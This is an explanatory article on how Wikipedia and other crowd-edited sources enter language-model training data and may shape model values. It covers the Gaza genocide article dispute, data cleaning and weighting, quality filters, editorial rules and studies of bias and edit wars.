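# How contested crowd-edited sources shape the values absorbed by language models

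## What are crowd-edited sources, and what does it mean for a model to absorb values?

Crowd-edited sources are reference works that many people, mostly volunteers, can write and change. Wikipedia is the best known. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on these works because the text is free, plentiful and mostly well written. The volunteers often disagree about what an article should contain, and those who prevail determine which version models are trained on. How much the editors' choices affect the text models produce is disputed.

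In November 2025, a dispute between Wikipedia editors became public when Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, said on CNN that the English article "Gaza genocide" fell short of Wikipedia's standards of neutrality. Its first sentence defined the subject as the "ongoing, intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) recounts that Wales suggested a different approach: "Multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies have described or rejected the characterization" of Israel's conduct as genocide. Wales has no more authority over an article than any other volunteer, and one editor told him to "show your homework and argue your position". Administrators had locked the page against editing before he commented, according to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*. A year later, the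 article still opened with the same definition.

Both wordings are consistent with the same record of who has concluded what. A United Nations commission of inquiry and the International Association of Genocide Scholars have found that Israel is committing genocide; Israel and some other governments reject the finding. The wordings differ in who makes the claim. The existing sentence makes it in the encyclopedia's own voice, with Israel as the perpetrator and intent as part of the definition. A model that learned from many sentences like it would tend to write about the genocide as an established event. Wales's version puts the word "genocide" next to "rejected" without indicating how many authorities are on each side, or which ones. A model that learned from many sentences like that would tend to treat the genocide as an open question. Neither wording is neutral just because of its grammar.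 Whether a single sentence could affect a model trained on trillions of words is a separate question.

### How a wiki works

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages. On Wikipedia, a reader opens an article in an editing box, changes the text, adds a short note explaining why and publishes the new version, which on most articles replaces the old one immediately. Past versions remain public in each article's revision history, which lists the time of each change and the account that made it.

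Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* defines a revert as an edit that restores all or part of a page to an earlier version, whether the editor clicks an "undo" link or retypes the old text by hand. To keep two editors from reversing each other endlessly, a rule limits how often one editor may revert the same page. Editors are meant to argue instead on the talk page, a discussion page attached to each article, which is where Wales posted his proposal.

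In *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, Baker and Al Sawadi (2026) compared 40 English articles on uncontroversial topics with 40 on politically or culturally controversial ones, from January 2021 to March 2025. The controversial articles had significantly more reverts, and their talk pages had more disputes over sources and more accusations of ideological bias. A further sample of 20 Arabic articles had fewer edits, fewer reverts and less debate, so a quiet revision history may mean only that few people were editing, rather than that they agreed.

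Volunteers write each of Wikipedia's 348 active language editions independently, under rules that have diverged. The English edition is the largest, with about 7.3 million of the 68 million articles. Wikidata, a sister project, stores facts as data rather than prose. For example, its entry for milk can pair the property "colour" with the value "white". A property can take several values, and editors can rank one as preferred, so they can disagree there too.

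Baidu Baike has more entries than any other Chinese-language online encyclopedia. The search company Baidu owns it and reviews edits before they appear, and Chinese law requires the company to censor it. Only registered users can edit. Ordinary users can no longer see an entry's old versions, so it is hard for outsiders to trace who changed what.

Wikipedia readers can see disagreements in the edit histories and talk pages, and contested claims carry warnings. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, counts this openness in Wikipedia's favour. Much of this information is lost before the text reaches a model. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, regularly publishes snapshots, which are copies of a whole encyclopedia at one moment. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes how researchers then remove pages that are not articles and strip out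 the formatting code, which leaves something close to plain prose. The Foundation publishes the talk pages too, but researchers have made them into datasets only in occasional one-off projects. A model is therefore usually trained on the wording in place on the day of the copy, without the arguments that led to it.

### How a model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is about 2.3 if the probability was 10% and about 0.7 if it was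 50%. Pretraining lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens.

This procedure does not separate facts from attitudes. A model needs a fact to predict the word after "The capital of France is", and it needs some information about how people write about a politician to predict which adjective comes before that politician's name. Both are stored in the same parameters. A model trained on both versions of the Gaza sentence will give some probability to each, depending on how common each kind of phrasing is and on the text that comes before it. Some text also has more influence than other text, because developers often train a model on Wikipedia text more often than its size would imply (upweighting) and use programs called quality filters to choose among web pages.

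Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers typically train it on example answers, then on judgements about which of two answers is better, and many add rewards for answers that a program can check. This material is small compared with the pretraining corpus, but it directly affects how the model responds to a person, and developers make most of the choices in it, rather than encyclopedia editors. Some of the material still comes from Wikipedia. Johnson and colleagues list question-answering datasets that researchers built from its articles.

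### What counts as a value

Here, a language model's "values" means four patterns in what it writes, which researchers can measure. In ordinary speech, a person's values are commitments they would give something up for. Whether a model has anything like that is a hard question, but researchers can study the influence of training text without answering it.

Researchers have studied associations and tone the longest. These are the words and feelings that are linked to some groups of people more than to others. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace this research to Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, who showed in 2017 that regularities in a body of text produce measurable gender and racial associations in a system that learns from it.

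A model's values also affect which facts it mentions. Asked for three sentences on a politician, it may bring up an election victory, a divorce or a fraud investigation. All three may have happened, but a short answer can't include everything, so it reflects a judgement about which facts matter most.

A stance is a model's support for or opposition to a stated policy. Researchers measure it across many wordings of a question, since a single answer may mostly reflect the phrasing. Even then, the stance may vary with the language of the prompt. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), every model gave its most pronounced left-libertarian answers in English, while its answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were more centrist or right-leaning, depending on the model.

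The default viewpoint, the one a text takes without marking it as anyone's, is the hardest of the four to see. For example, a model has a default if it takes "the civil war" to mean the American one when nothing else in the text indicates which war is meant. Wikipedia's defaults plausibly follow its editors. Among the most active editors of the articles Baker and Al Sawadi sampled, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan in 67.9% of 800 observations, and publicly identified as female in 14.2%. Those figures depend on what editors choose to disclose, so the true share of women could be higher, though Yasseri also puts the share of men on the English edition at 80% to 90%. Yasseri adds that volunteers are allowed to cite only published material, so an article inherits the leanings of the press and the universities, however fair-minded its editors are.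 Both points explain why one might expect a default and where to look for it, but they don't show what any particular article contains.

### Slant and error

None of these patterns requires a false statement. A factual error is a claim that evidence can refute, such as a wrong date of death. Slant is a consistent tilt in how a text or model treats one side of a question, and a text can be slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate.

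Two articles about the same dam could both be accurate and still leave readers with very different views of it. In a hypothetical case, one article reports that the dam supplies electricity to 400,000 homes, that the engineers finished it ahead of schedule, and that it ended the spring floods that used to kill people downstream. The other reports that its reservoir drowned eleven villages, that fewer than half of the displaced families received compensation, and that the fish catch below it fell by two-thirds. A model trained only on the first article would learn nothing false, but it would tend to connect the dam with electricity and safety and would have little basis for mentioning the villages. Correcting errors would not solve this problem, because someone has to notice what the article leaves out.

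A text can be slanted in this sense because the evidence favors one side, so the term is not a criticism. Most readers would want an article on vaccines to treat the claim that they cause autism as wrong, and that is a slant. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* likewise allows that part of the models' leftward lean may reflect an expert consensus that coincides with progressive positions. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires proportionate coverage rather than equal space, which leaves editors to argue about the right proportion. The Gaza dispute was largely an argument of this kind. Wales complained that the article's framing presented a contested conclusion as fact.

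### Four claims in a chain

The idea that crowd-edited sources shape the values of language models combines four claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. The source is skewed. To show this, someone has to compare the articles with something outside them, such as the published literature or another language edition.
2. The skew enters the training data. It might not: editors may revert a tilted sentence before the snapshot, or a filter may discard the page, or other text may outweigh it.
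3. The skew changes the model. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in the text at issue.
4. The change survives post-training. This takes a comparison between a base model and the assistant that the developer made from it.

A person who is 80% sure of each of the four claims in this chain, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. The effect can also shrink at each step.

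People often prove one claim and assert the rest. Semafor, in *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025), explained the fight over the article partly by saying that AI chatbots take a large share of their information from Wikipedia. That may be true, but a chatbot can also look up a Wikipedia page while answering and repeat it without the page having had any effect on the model. Others infer the influence of training data from a model's answers. Yasseri cites a study in which four leading models all answered political questions somewhat left of centre, and argues that an encyclopedia written by such a model could hardly escape the biases of the same training data. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* is more careful and offers the composition of the training data as "one possible explanation" for the lean it measured. Post-training could also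 explain it.

Bladon and Bent tested that alternative. They took seven base models and the chat models the same developers had built from them, and gave each one short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries to cancel any preference for whichever came first. If pretraining data were the source of national bias, the base models should already have favoured some countries over others, but six of the seven were close to neutral. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was statistically indistinguishable from neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

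"Close to neutral" slightly understates the skew, since the base model in that group furthest from neutral disfavoured China by about two to one. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal. Still, the result weakens the case for treating a skewed corpus as sufficient proof of a skewed chatbot.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) follows one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through the versions its developers released from successive stages of training. By the paper's measure, the biased proportion was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers and 51.5% by the end. Nearly all of the growth was in what the paper classes as shallow bias. Deep bias rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%, so most of it was in place before post-training began. These figures don't show which part of the pretraining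 text it came from.

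## How does Wikipedia's text get into a model?

Developers download Wikipedia and train models on it. Its text can also enter a training corpus through websites that copy it, or through other models that rewrite its articles or turn them into questions. For some years, developers also used Wikipedia as a standard for choosing other web pages to train on. A chatbot with a search tool can fetch an article while answering, which involves no training.

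### From snapshot to plain text

The Wikimedia Foundation has published snapshots of Wikipedia since at least 2005. They come in wikitext, the markup that editors type. Johnson and colleagues recount that the foundation did not prepare them for language research, so researchers cleaned them in many different ways.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, documents this step for its open model Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers took the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia and of Wikibooks, its textbook project. They removed the markup with a program called WikiExtractor, then discarded every page of 25 words or fewer to get rid of templates and pages that the program had failed to read. The snapshot dates from March 2023, before the war in Gaza began that October, so it contains no version of the sentence that Wales objected to. Olmo 3, which came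 out in late 2025, could have picked up that article only from other data, such as its web pages, which run to the end of 2024.

The cleaned text usually lacks not only the talk pages and old versions but also the banners that warn readers of a neutrality dispute, because banners are markup. *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, from Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, lists other things the usual scripts discard, including the latest revision's date and editor, the tables, the fact boxes beside the text and the references. Wikimedia's description of its own plain-text dataset puts references among the "unwanted sections".

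Losing the references affects slant. Suppose an article states that a dam ruined the local fishery, with a footnote to a pamphlet by the dam's opponents. A reader can check the footnote and discount the claim, but the model is trained only on the sentence, which states the claim as fact. If the editors had written "opponents say that the dam ruined the fishery", the attribution would have survived because it is part of the sentence. The choice in the Gaza dispute between stating a claim as fact and attributing it therefore matters more in training text than on the website, where readers have other clues.

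Developers could keep more of Wikipedia's data than they do. A dataset that Wikimedia Enterprise (2025) released for machine learning left out references, but its May 2026 release includes them. The newer release covers about 10.5 million English and French articles, identifies the exact revision of each, and includes automatic estimates of how likely editors are to revert that revision. Developers who want only prose can still discard the references and revision data. Any snapshot also preserves edits that are live when it is taken, even if editors revert them soon afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit this.

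### How much of the training text is Wikipedia?

Developers give each source a weight, which is the average number of times the model sees its text during training. If source *i* has weight wᵢ and contains nᵢ tokens, its share of the training text is

share of source *i* = (wᵢ × nᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (wⱼ × nⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the sources. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, count 4.3 billion tokens in the 2024 English Wikipedia, against 600 billion in RefinedWeb, a single corpus of web pages. If a developer shows a model that Wikipedia text three times in a run of 6 trillion tokens, it supplies 12.9 billion of them, or about 0.2%. Seen once, it would supply 0.07%.

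Wikipedia's share of training text used to be far larger. English Wikipedia made up over 75% of the words Google used to train BERT, an influential early language model, in 2018. It was about 1.5% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together were 0.04% of the tokens in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.067% for Dolma 3, but that is Wikipedia's share of the documents in the larger pool from which the developers drew the training text.

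Olmo 3's developers didn't give Wikipedia extra weight in pretraining and used only about two-thirds of the Wikipedia tokens they had (2.51 billion of 3.69 billion). They repeated their mathematical web pages more than four times on average. To choose the mixture, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and predicted which would do best on a set of tests. They also reasoned that a small source has little effect among trillions of tokens and is better kept for midtraining, a short stage near the end of pretraining in which developers use selected data and usually make each adjustment to the model smaller.

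Wikipedia's share can be much higher in that stage, so a single percentage for the whole training run can hide how heavily the text is used near the end. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the institute's previous model, reports that 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 7.11% of a 50-billion-token midtraining mixture. In a 300-billion-token mixture, the developers included the same text four times, for a share of 4.86%. The text had also appeared earlier, in pretraining, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes. The chipmaker NVIDIA also gives better sources more weight, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) gives Wikipedia as its example of the high-quality data that dominates the later phases.

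Models for languages with less text online tend to depend more on Wikipedia. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose corpus of about 20 billion tokens is 3.1% Portuguese Wikipedia. That is more than seventy times English Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's pretraining data. *OPEN-1B* (2026), by contrast, used no separate Wikipedia snapshot, so any Wikipedia text in that model came from web crawls or other collections.

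Wikipedia's share of the text on a particular subject can differ greatly from these overall percentages. Thousands of news reports, speeches and blog posts discuss the war in Gaza, so one encyclopedia article is a tiny part of what a model learns about it. But almost all the text about a minor nineteenth-century politician may be a Wikipedia article and a few copies of it. The article's choice of facts could then dominate what the model learns about that person, even if Wikipedia's overall share is 0.04%.

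### Choosing other pages by Wikipedia's standard

Much of any web crawl is spam, menus and product listings. To remove it, a developer can collect a reference set of good text and a sample of ordinary web pages, then train a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps the pages with the highest scores or samples them more often.

For several years, the examples of good text used to filter web pages came largely from Wikipedia. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 filter for GPT-3 from the company's published description. The rebuilt filter compares the words and short phrases in a page with those in Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. For LLaMA, in 2023, Meta's examples were the pages that Wikipedia cites as references. Another method, CCNet, trains a small language model on Wikipedia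 and scores each web page by perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Pages with low perplexity count as good.

LLaMA's method may have given Wikipedia's editors influence over pages they had never seen. If editors decide that a tabloid is too unreliable to cite, its pages disappear from the references, and so from the classifier's examples of good pages. Other pages across the web that share the tabloid's style or main subjects may then score lower. A careful local paper with a similar style could score poorly, while a dishonest site that imitates a broadsheet might pass, because this kind of classifier responds to wording and cannot check facts.

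In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring this. They ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page. In one test they kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, and in another they removed the bottom 10%. A filter trained on Wikipedia's references kept 28% of the pages from news and media sites and 32% of those from self-described correspondents in the first test, and removed 25% of quilters' pages in the second. A filter trained on Wikipedia's articles kept 26% of the pages from universities and research groups in the first test, and removed 22% of those from cleaning and similar services in the second.

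These results show a strong preference for certain subjects and occupations. Lucy and colleagues didn't test for political slant, and no study seems to have traced how a change in Wikipedia's source rules affects which pages a filter keeps. A researcher could do this with fairly few resources by training the classifier twice, with and without one disputed outlet among the references, and comparing the pages it selects.

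A filter trained on Wikipedia tends to favor the kinds of pages that are more common in Wikipedia than on the web. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain that if a kind of page has share p of the reference set and share q of the web, an ideal classifier gives it a score of p ÷ (p + q). For example, if film pages are 4% of the reference set and 8% of the web, while chemistry pages are 2% and 1%, film pages score 0.33 and chemistry pages score 0.67, even though film is the more typical subject of the reference set.

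Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the effect by training small models on filtered data. Stricter filtering generally raised the models' scores on a science test, but with most reference sets it eventually made them worse at predicting the reference text itself. They did not test Wikipedia as a reference set, but the result is still a reason to doubt that Wikipedia's tone or opinions passed intact through the older filters.

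Recent open corpora mostly use other standards to select text. Olmo 3's filter took its good examples from chatbot conversations, instruction data and plain-language explanations on Reddit. OPEN-1B relies on two existing web collections, one with a similar filter and the other with a classifier that scores educational value. In both cases, Wikipedia's citations no longer directly affect which text is selected.

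A developer can also skip the classifier and train on the cited pages directly. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models trained on a corpus that was 6.0% Wikipedia and 7.4% "Wikiref", which appears to be text from the pages that Wikipedia cites. In such a corpus, Wikipedia editors' choice of sources affects the training text at least as much as their prose does.

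### Copies, questions and rewrites

Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to republish its articles, and many websites do. Developers remove most duplicates. Olmo 3's developers cut their web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, keeping the page with the latest crawl date when they found near-identical ones. Because this is the date a crawler visited the page, an outdated copy on another site could displace a newer version of the article. They describe this step only for web pages, so an article could appear in the training text twice, once from the snapshot and once from the crawl. They also repeated the best-scoring web pages up to seven times. The 0.04% figure is therefore best read as a minimum.

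Wikidata is harder to trace. It is not among the pretraining sources listed for Olmo 3 or OPEN-1B, and its share of other developers' corpora is unclear. It does appear in more specialised material. Johnson and colleagues mention a dataset that pairs English questions with the formal queries needed to answer them from Wikidata.

Wikipedia's text also reaches models through question-and-answer sets. Olmo 3's developers used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model to write reading-comprehension questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. This material supplied 3 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token midtraining mixture, more than the Wikipedia articles supplied in pretraining.

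NVIDIA tested the effect of a similar set. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how the developers extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles, had a Qwen model turn each into a question, and added the questions to the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. The smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%. This is good evidence that a modest amount of Wikipedia-derived text, added late in training, changes which facts a model can produce. The test did not measure values, but the question format could affect them. A question normally has one correct answer, so if the extraction step picks up a contested sentence that Wikipedia states as fact, the contested part may become the answer.

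Models also rewrite whole articles. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used a Qwen3 model to revise English Wikipedia for clarity and formatting, after removing the references, notes and external links. A slant can survive rewriting. When Graf and colleagues passed planted claims through synthetic rewriting, about two-thirds kept their meaning. Those claims were propaganda in web comments, so the proportion for Wikipedia could be quite different. Rewriting could also add a slant. The chat version of Qwen 2.5, an earlier model in the same series, strongly favoured China in Bladon and Bent's test, although that doesn't show that Qwen3 added a slant to these articles.

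Once such rewrites are published, other developers use them too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, some 70% of them from NVIDIA's released collections, including the one with the rewritten Wikipedia. A developer who uses such collections can train on both the Wikipedia editors' version of an article and Qwen's rewrite without having prepared either.

### Looking a page up

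In live lookup, the software around the model runs a search, fetches a page and adds its text to the user's question. The model can then draw on that text in its answer, but its parameters don't change. An edit to the page can affect answers the same day. After a correction, later searches should return the new text, perhaps with a delay if the search company keeps stored copies.

Training is slower both to take in Wikipedia's text and to drop it. Olmo 3's Wikipedia text was more than two and a half years old when the model came out. A false statement in that text would stay there however quickly editors corrected the live page, and removing its influence on the model would take further training. Wikimedia Enterprise says English Wikipedia is edited once every six seconds on average. It considers snapshots usually fine for pretraining but recommends current data for anything that answers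 users' questions.

Studies that test only chatbots can easily confuse the two routes. Turning off search helps, if the product allows it, but running an open model on a machine without internet access is safer. Researchers can also check dates. If a chatbot repeats wording that first appeared on Wikipedia after the model's training data ends, the wording probably came from a lookup, unless the editors took it from an older source in the training data.

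The difference is especially important for values, because a fetched article affects the answer at hand, while a tendency in the model's parameters can affect answers on subjects the chatbot never searches for.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders generally lack the numbers to calculate Wikipedia's share of the training data for the commercial models that most people use. OpenAI listed GPT-3's main data sources and their weights in 2020, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no such breakdown. Lucy and colleagues needed to reproduce developers' filters and found some descriptions too vague to follow and others missing.

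*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the report on a model called Soofi S, notes that many developers who release a model's parameters leave out the exact data mixture. The Soofi S developers list each source's tokens and number of repeats for every phase of training, which is enough to apply the formula. NVIDIA lists Wikipedia as one of its data categories and releases many of its datasets. Disclosure laws may reveal more, but for now the most reliable figures come from open models, most of which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could weight Wikipedia very differently.

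## How are editorial disputes settled, and what is left in the text?

A model trained on Wikipedia learns from sentences that other editors have left in place, however much weight the developer gives the source. Hardly anyone objects to these sentences on most subjects, but editors argue about a few subjects for years. The rules for these arguments cover sources and conduct, and they don't directly settle the underlying disagreements about values.

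### The rules

Wikipedia's main content rule, neutral point of view, requires an article to represent the significant views in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. On the choice at the centre of the Gaza dispute, the rule is that editors should state uncontested facts in the encyclopedia's own voice, attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and avoid presenting seriously contested claims as facts. It gives no test for when a claim is seriously contested. In Duffy's *The ADL says Wikipedia contains antisemitic bias*, Loren Terveen, a computer scientist who studies Wikipedia, points out that editors have to interpret the rule and will argue about it.

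If a claim might be challenged, a rule called verifiability requires that readers be able to check it against a reliable published source. An editor's personal knowledge doesn't count, and neither do an editor's own conclusions from raw records such as census tables. Editors also keep a public list of ratings for sources that come up often, and they decide each rating by discussion. The ratings range from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated", which means that editors should almost never cite the source. A source's rating can differ by subject.

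When editors disagree about an article, they should look for consensus, which is judged by the rules and the quality of the arguments, not by counting votes. If they can't agree on the talk page, one of them can open a request for comment, which invites outsiders to join in. An experienced editor who took no part then reads the discussion and announces the result. If there is no consensus, the wording in place when the dispute began usually stays, which favours whoever wrote it.

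Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers granted by other editors, can limit which accounts can edit a page. On articles about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, an editor needs an account at least 30 days old with 500 edits. The worst disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 volunteers elected by other editors. It judges how people behaved and can ban them from a topic or the whole site, but it doesn't normally rule on what an article should say. When it bans someone, that person's text stays until another editor changes it.

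### What editors fight over

Wikipedia editors have to argue about something the rules cover, such as a title, a first sentence, a label or a source. They can't win an argument about Israel, for example, by saying that it is in the wrong or in the right.

In June 2024, Israeli forces killed many Palestinians while freeing four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza. Wikipedia's article was titled "Nuseirat rescue and massacre", and the Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?* reports a decision that barred any change to the title until at least August 2026. Vlad Khaykin of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, objected that "massacre" is a verdict rather than a neutral description. That seems right, but a title that mentioned only the rescue would also reflect a judgement about which fact matters most.

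The "Gaza genocide" article has a similar history. Its title began "Allegations of genocide" until July 2024, when editors dropped the first two words and changed the article's subject from an allegation to an event. When Wales objected to the first sentence, the title already made the same claim.

Wikipedia editors also fight over labels in American politics. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an account hostile to Wikipedia, describes a heated talk-page dispute over applying the word "czar" to Kamala Harris's role on border policy.

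When editors settle a dispute over sources, they can also decide many other disputes in advance. Suppose 20 publications discuss whether a term applies to some event, and 12 accept it while 8 reject it. Under the neutrality rule, the article should present acceptance as the majority view and give the dissenters a good deal of space. If editors then rate five of the dissenting publications unreliable, the count becomes 12 to 3, and the dissent looks marginal. The five may well deserve their rating, but the article's treatment of the question has changed without anyone finding a new fact about the event.

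In June 2024, Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict because it does both advocacy and research. They rated it generally reliable on other topics. Jewish Insider's *Inside the war over Israel at Wikipedia* (2024) found that some of the most active editors on the conflict were not neutral. One of them posted more than sixty comments opposing the ADL and called Israel racist.

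### What conflict does to articles

Serious conflict is rare. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, searched the history of the English edition up to January 2010 for edit wars. They looked for pairs of editors who had each reverted the other, and scored each pair by the smaller of the two editors' edit counts on that article. If an editor with 400 edits and another with 150 revert each other, they add 150 points. A vandal with two edits who fights the same veteran adds only two. The controversy score of an article is

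M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

where E is the number of editors who took part in mutual reverts, and Nᵈ and Nʳ are the edit counts of the reverted and the reverting editor. The sum leaves out the top pair, so that a feud between two people doesn't count as a war.

Yasseri and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement and set the threshold for a controversial article at 1,000. About 12,000 of 3.2 million articles (0.4%) passed it, and fewer than 100 scored above a million. Most controversial articles either calmed down after one long fight or never settled. In those that never settled, new editors kept replacing the ones who left.

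Yasseri and colleagues concluded that debates "rarely conclude on the basis of merit" and usually stopped because someone intervened, people were exhausted or one side clearly outnumbered the other. They based this on their impression from reading talk pages rather than a count. They did measure how concentrated the fighting was, and in many articles five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score. In a comparison of 80 English articles that runs to 2025, Baker and Al Sawadi also report that small groups dominated discussion more often on controversial topics, so the pattern has probably lasted.

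An edit war doesn't necessarily leave an article slanted. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared the slant of 3,918 Wikipedia articles on US politics with that of Encyclopædia Britannica's articles on the same topics, all as they stood in June 2012. It measured slant using 1,000 phrases that one American party favours more than the other, such as "death tax", the Republican term for the estate tax. An article's slant was negative if its phrases leaned Democratic and positive if they leaned Republican, and its bias was the size of the slant in either direction.

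Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic. Wikipedia leaned further, and its articles were also more biased, but they were much longer, averaging 4,113 words against Britannica's 1,778, which gave them more room for loaded phrases. Per word, Wikipedia's volunteer-written articles were slightly less biased than Britannica's expert-written ones, by a margin that Greenstein and Zhu consider barely meaningful. The per-word figure is arguably the better guide to what a language model absorbs, because a model learns from every token.

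Revision seemed to reduce bias, though slowly. Doubling an article's revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, while doubling its length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The average article, with 1,924 revisions, had not reached Britannica's level of bias, but the most heavily revised articles had. These are correlations, and agreement with Britannica doesn't prove neutrality. Counting party phrases also misses slant in the choice of facts and the tone of an article towards a politician. The researcher David Rozado has measured tone separately.

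An article's quality may also depend on the political mix of its editors. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) estimated editors' politics from how much text they had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. This estimate is noisy, and correlated at only 0.35 with party identification among the 28 survey respondents used to check it. The researchers found that, across some 230,000 articles on politics, social issues and science, groups with a wider spread of political views had produced articles that scored higher on a program Wikimedia staff had built to grade quality.

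For political articles, a one-unit rise in the variance of editors' scores went with odds of a higher quality grade about 18.6 times as high. Scores run from −1 to 1, so one unit is the largest variance possible. The variance across all editors of political articles was 0.04, and a rise of that size would go with odds about 12% higher. Mixed groups also argued at greater length, cited Wikipedia's policies more often and had fewer hostile exchanges. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) reports something similar on the Serbian Wikipedia, where political disagreement among the editors seems to have been a strength. Neither result shows that mixed groups write more neutral articles, because quality grades don't measure neutrality.

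The data in the three large quantitative studies end in 2010, 2012 and 2016. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) points out that few studies have examined how volunteer editors cope during politically sensitive periods. For the war in Gaza, most of the detailed evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome.

### The Israeli-Palestinian articles

In January 2025, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the topic of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict over concerns about bad-faith editing, and it restricted articles strictly about the conflict to experienced accounts. The Algemeiner's *'Malicious' Wikipedia Editors Manipulated Site's Coverage of Israel, ADL Report Alleges* (2025) partly credits an October 2024 exposé by the journalist Ashley Rindsberg, which described a network of about 40 editors who had made about 850,000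 edits to nearly 10,000 articles and shifted their framing against Israel.

The ADL praised the bans and two months later published a much broader accusation. Its report *Editing for Hate* names no accounts but alleges that at least 30 editors had worked together for years to play up criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. Six of the 30 had received topic bans, which suggests that the ADL had not accused the other two people the committee sanctioned.

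The ADL is a party to this dispute. It has long defended Israel and campaigned against antisemitism, and its partner on the report, Builders for Tomorrow, exists to combat what it calls "anti-Jewish and anti-West ideologies". Wikipedia's editors had also rated the ADL unreliable on this subject nine months earlier. None of this makes its findings false, but it is a reason to examine the method closely.

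The ADL picked its 30 editors by how soon after one another they edited pages about Israel, Jews or the Palestinians. It then compared them with three other groups of 30.

| Group of 30 editors | Messages mentioning a fellow member, 12 months | Edits within an hour of a fellow member's on the same page, 10 years | The same, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused of coordinating | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
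| Most active on the Israel–Hamas war article | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| Most active on the China–United States article | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
| Random choice from the 5,000 most active | 6 | 486 | 42 |

The timing columns are close to circular, because the ADL selected people who edited soon after one another and then found that they did. Even so, the timing of the group that worked on the war article came fairly close to theirs in the last 12 months. The message counts are better evidence, although people who have argued over the same articles for a decade have many reasons to mention each other. The report's headline claim that the 30 were "as much as 18x more active" in group communication doesn't match its counts, which give ratios of about 4, 28 and 168.

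The accused editors also voted the same way 90% of the time on which articles to keep, compared with 68% for the war-article group. That is consistent with a conspiracy, but also with 30 people who agree with each other. A fairer test would have used the same method to find 30 editors sympathetic to Israel and compared the two groups. To argue that the accused editors were in contact outside Wikipedia, which its rules forbid, the ADL relies on the timing and on earlier investigations of some of the same people.

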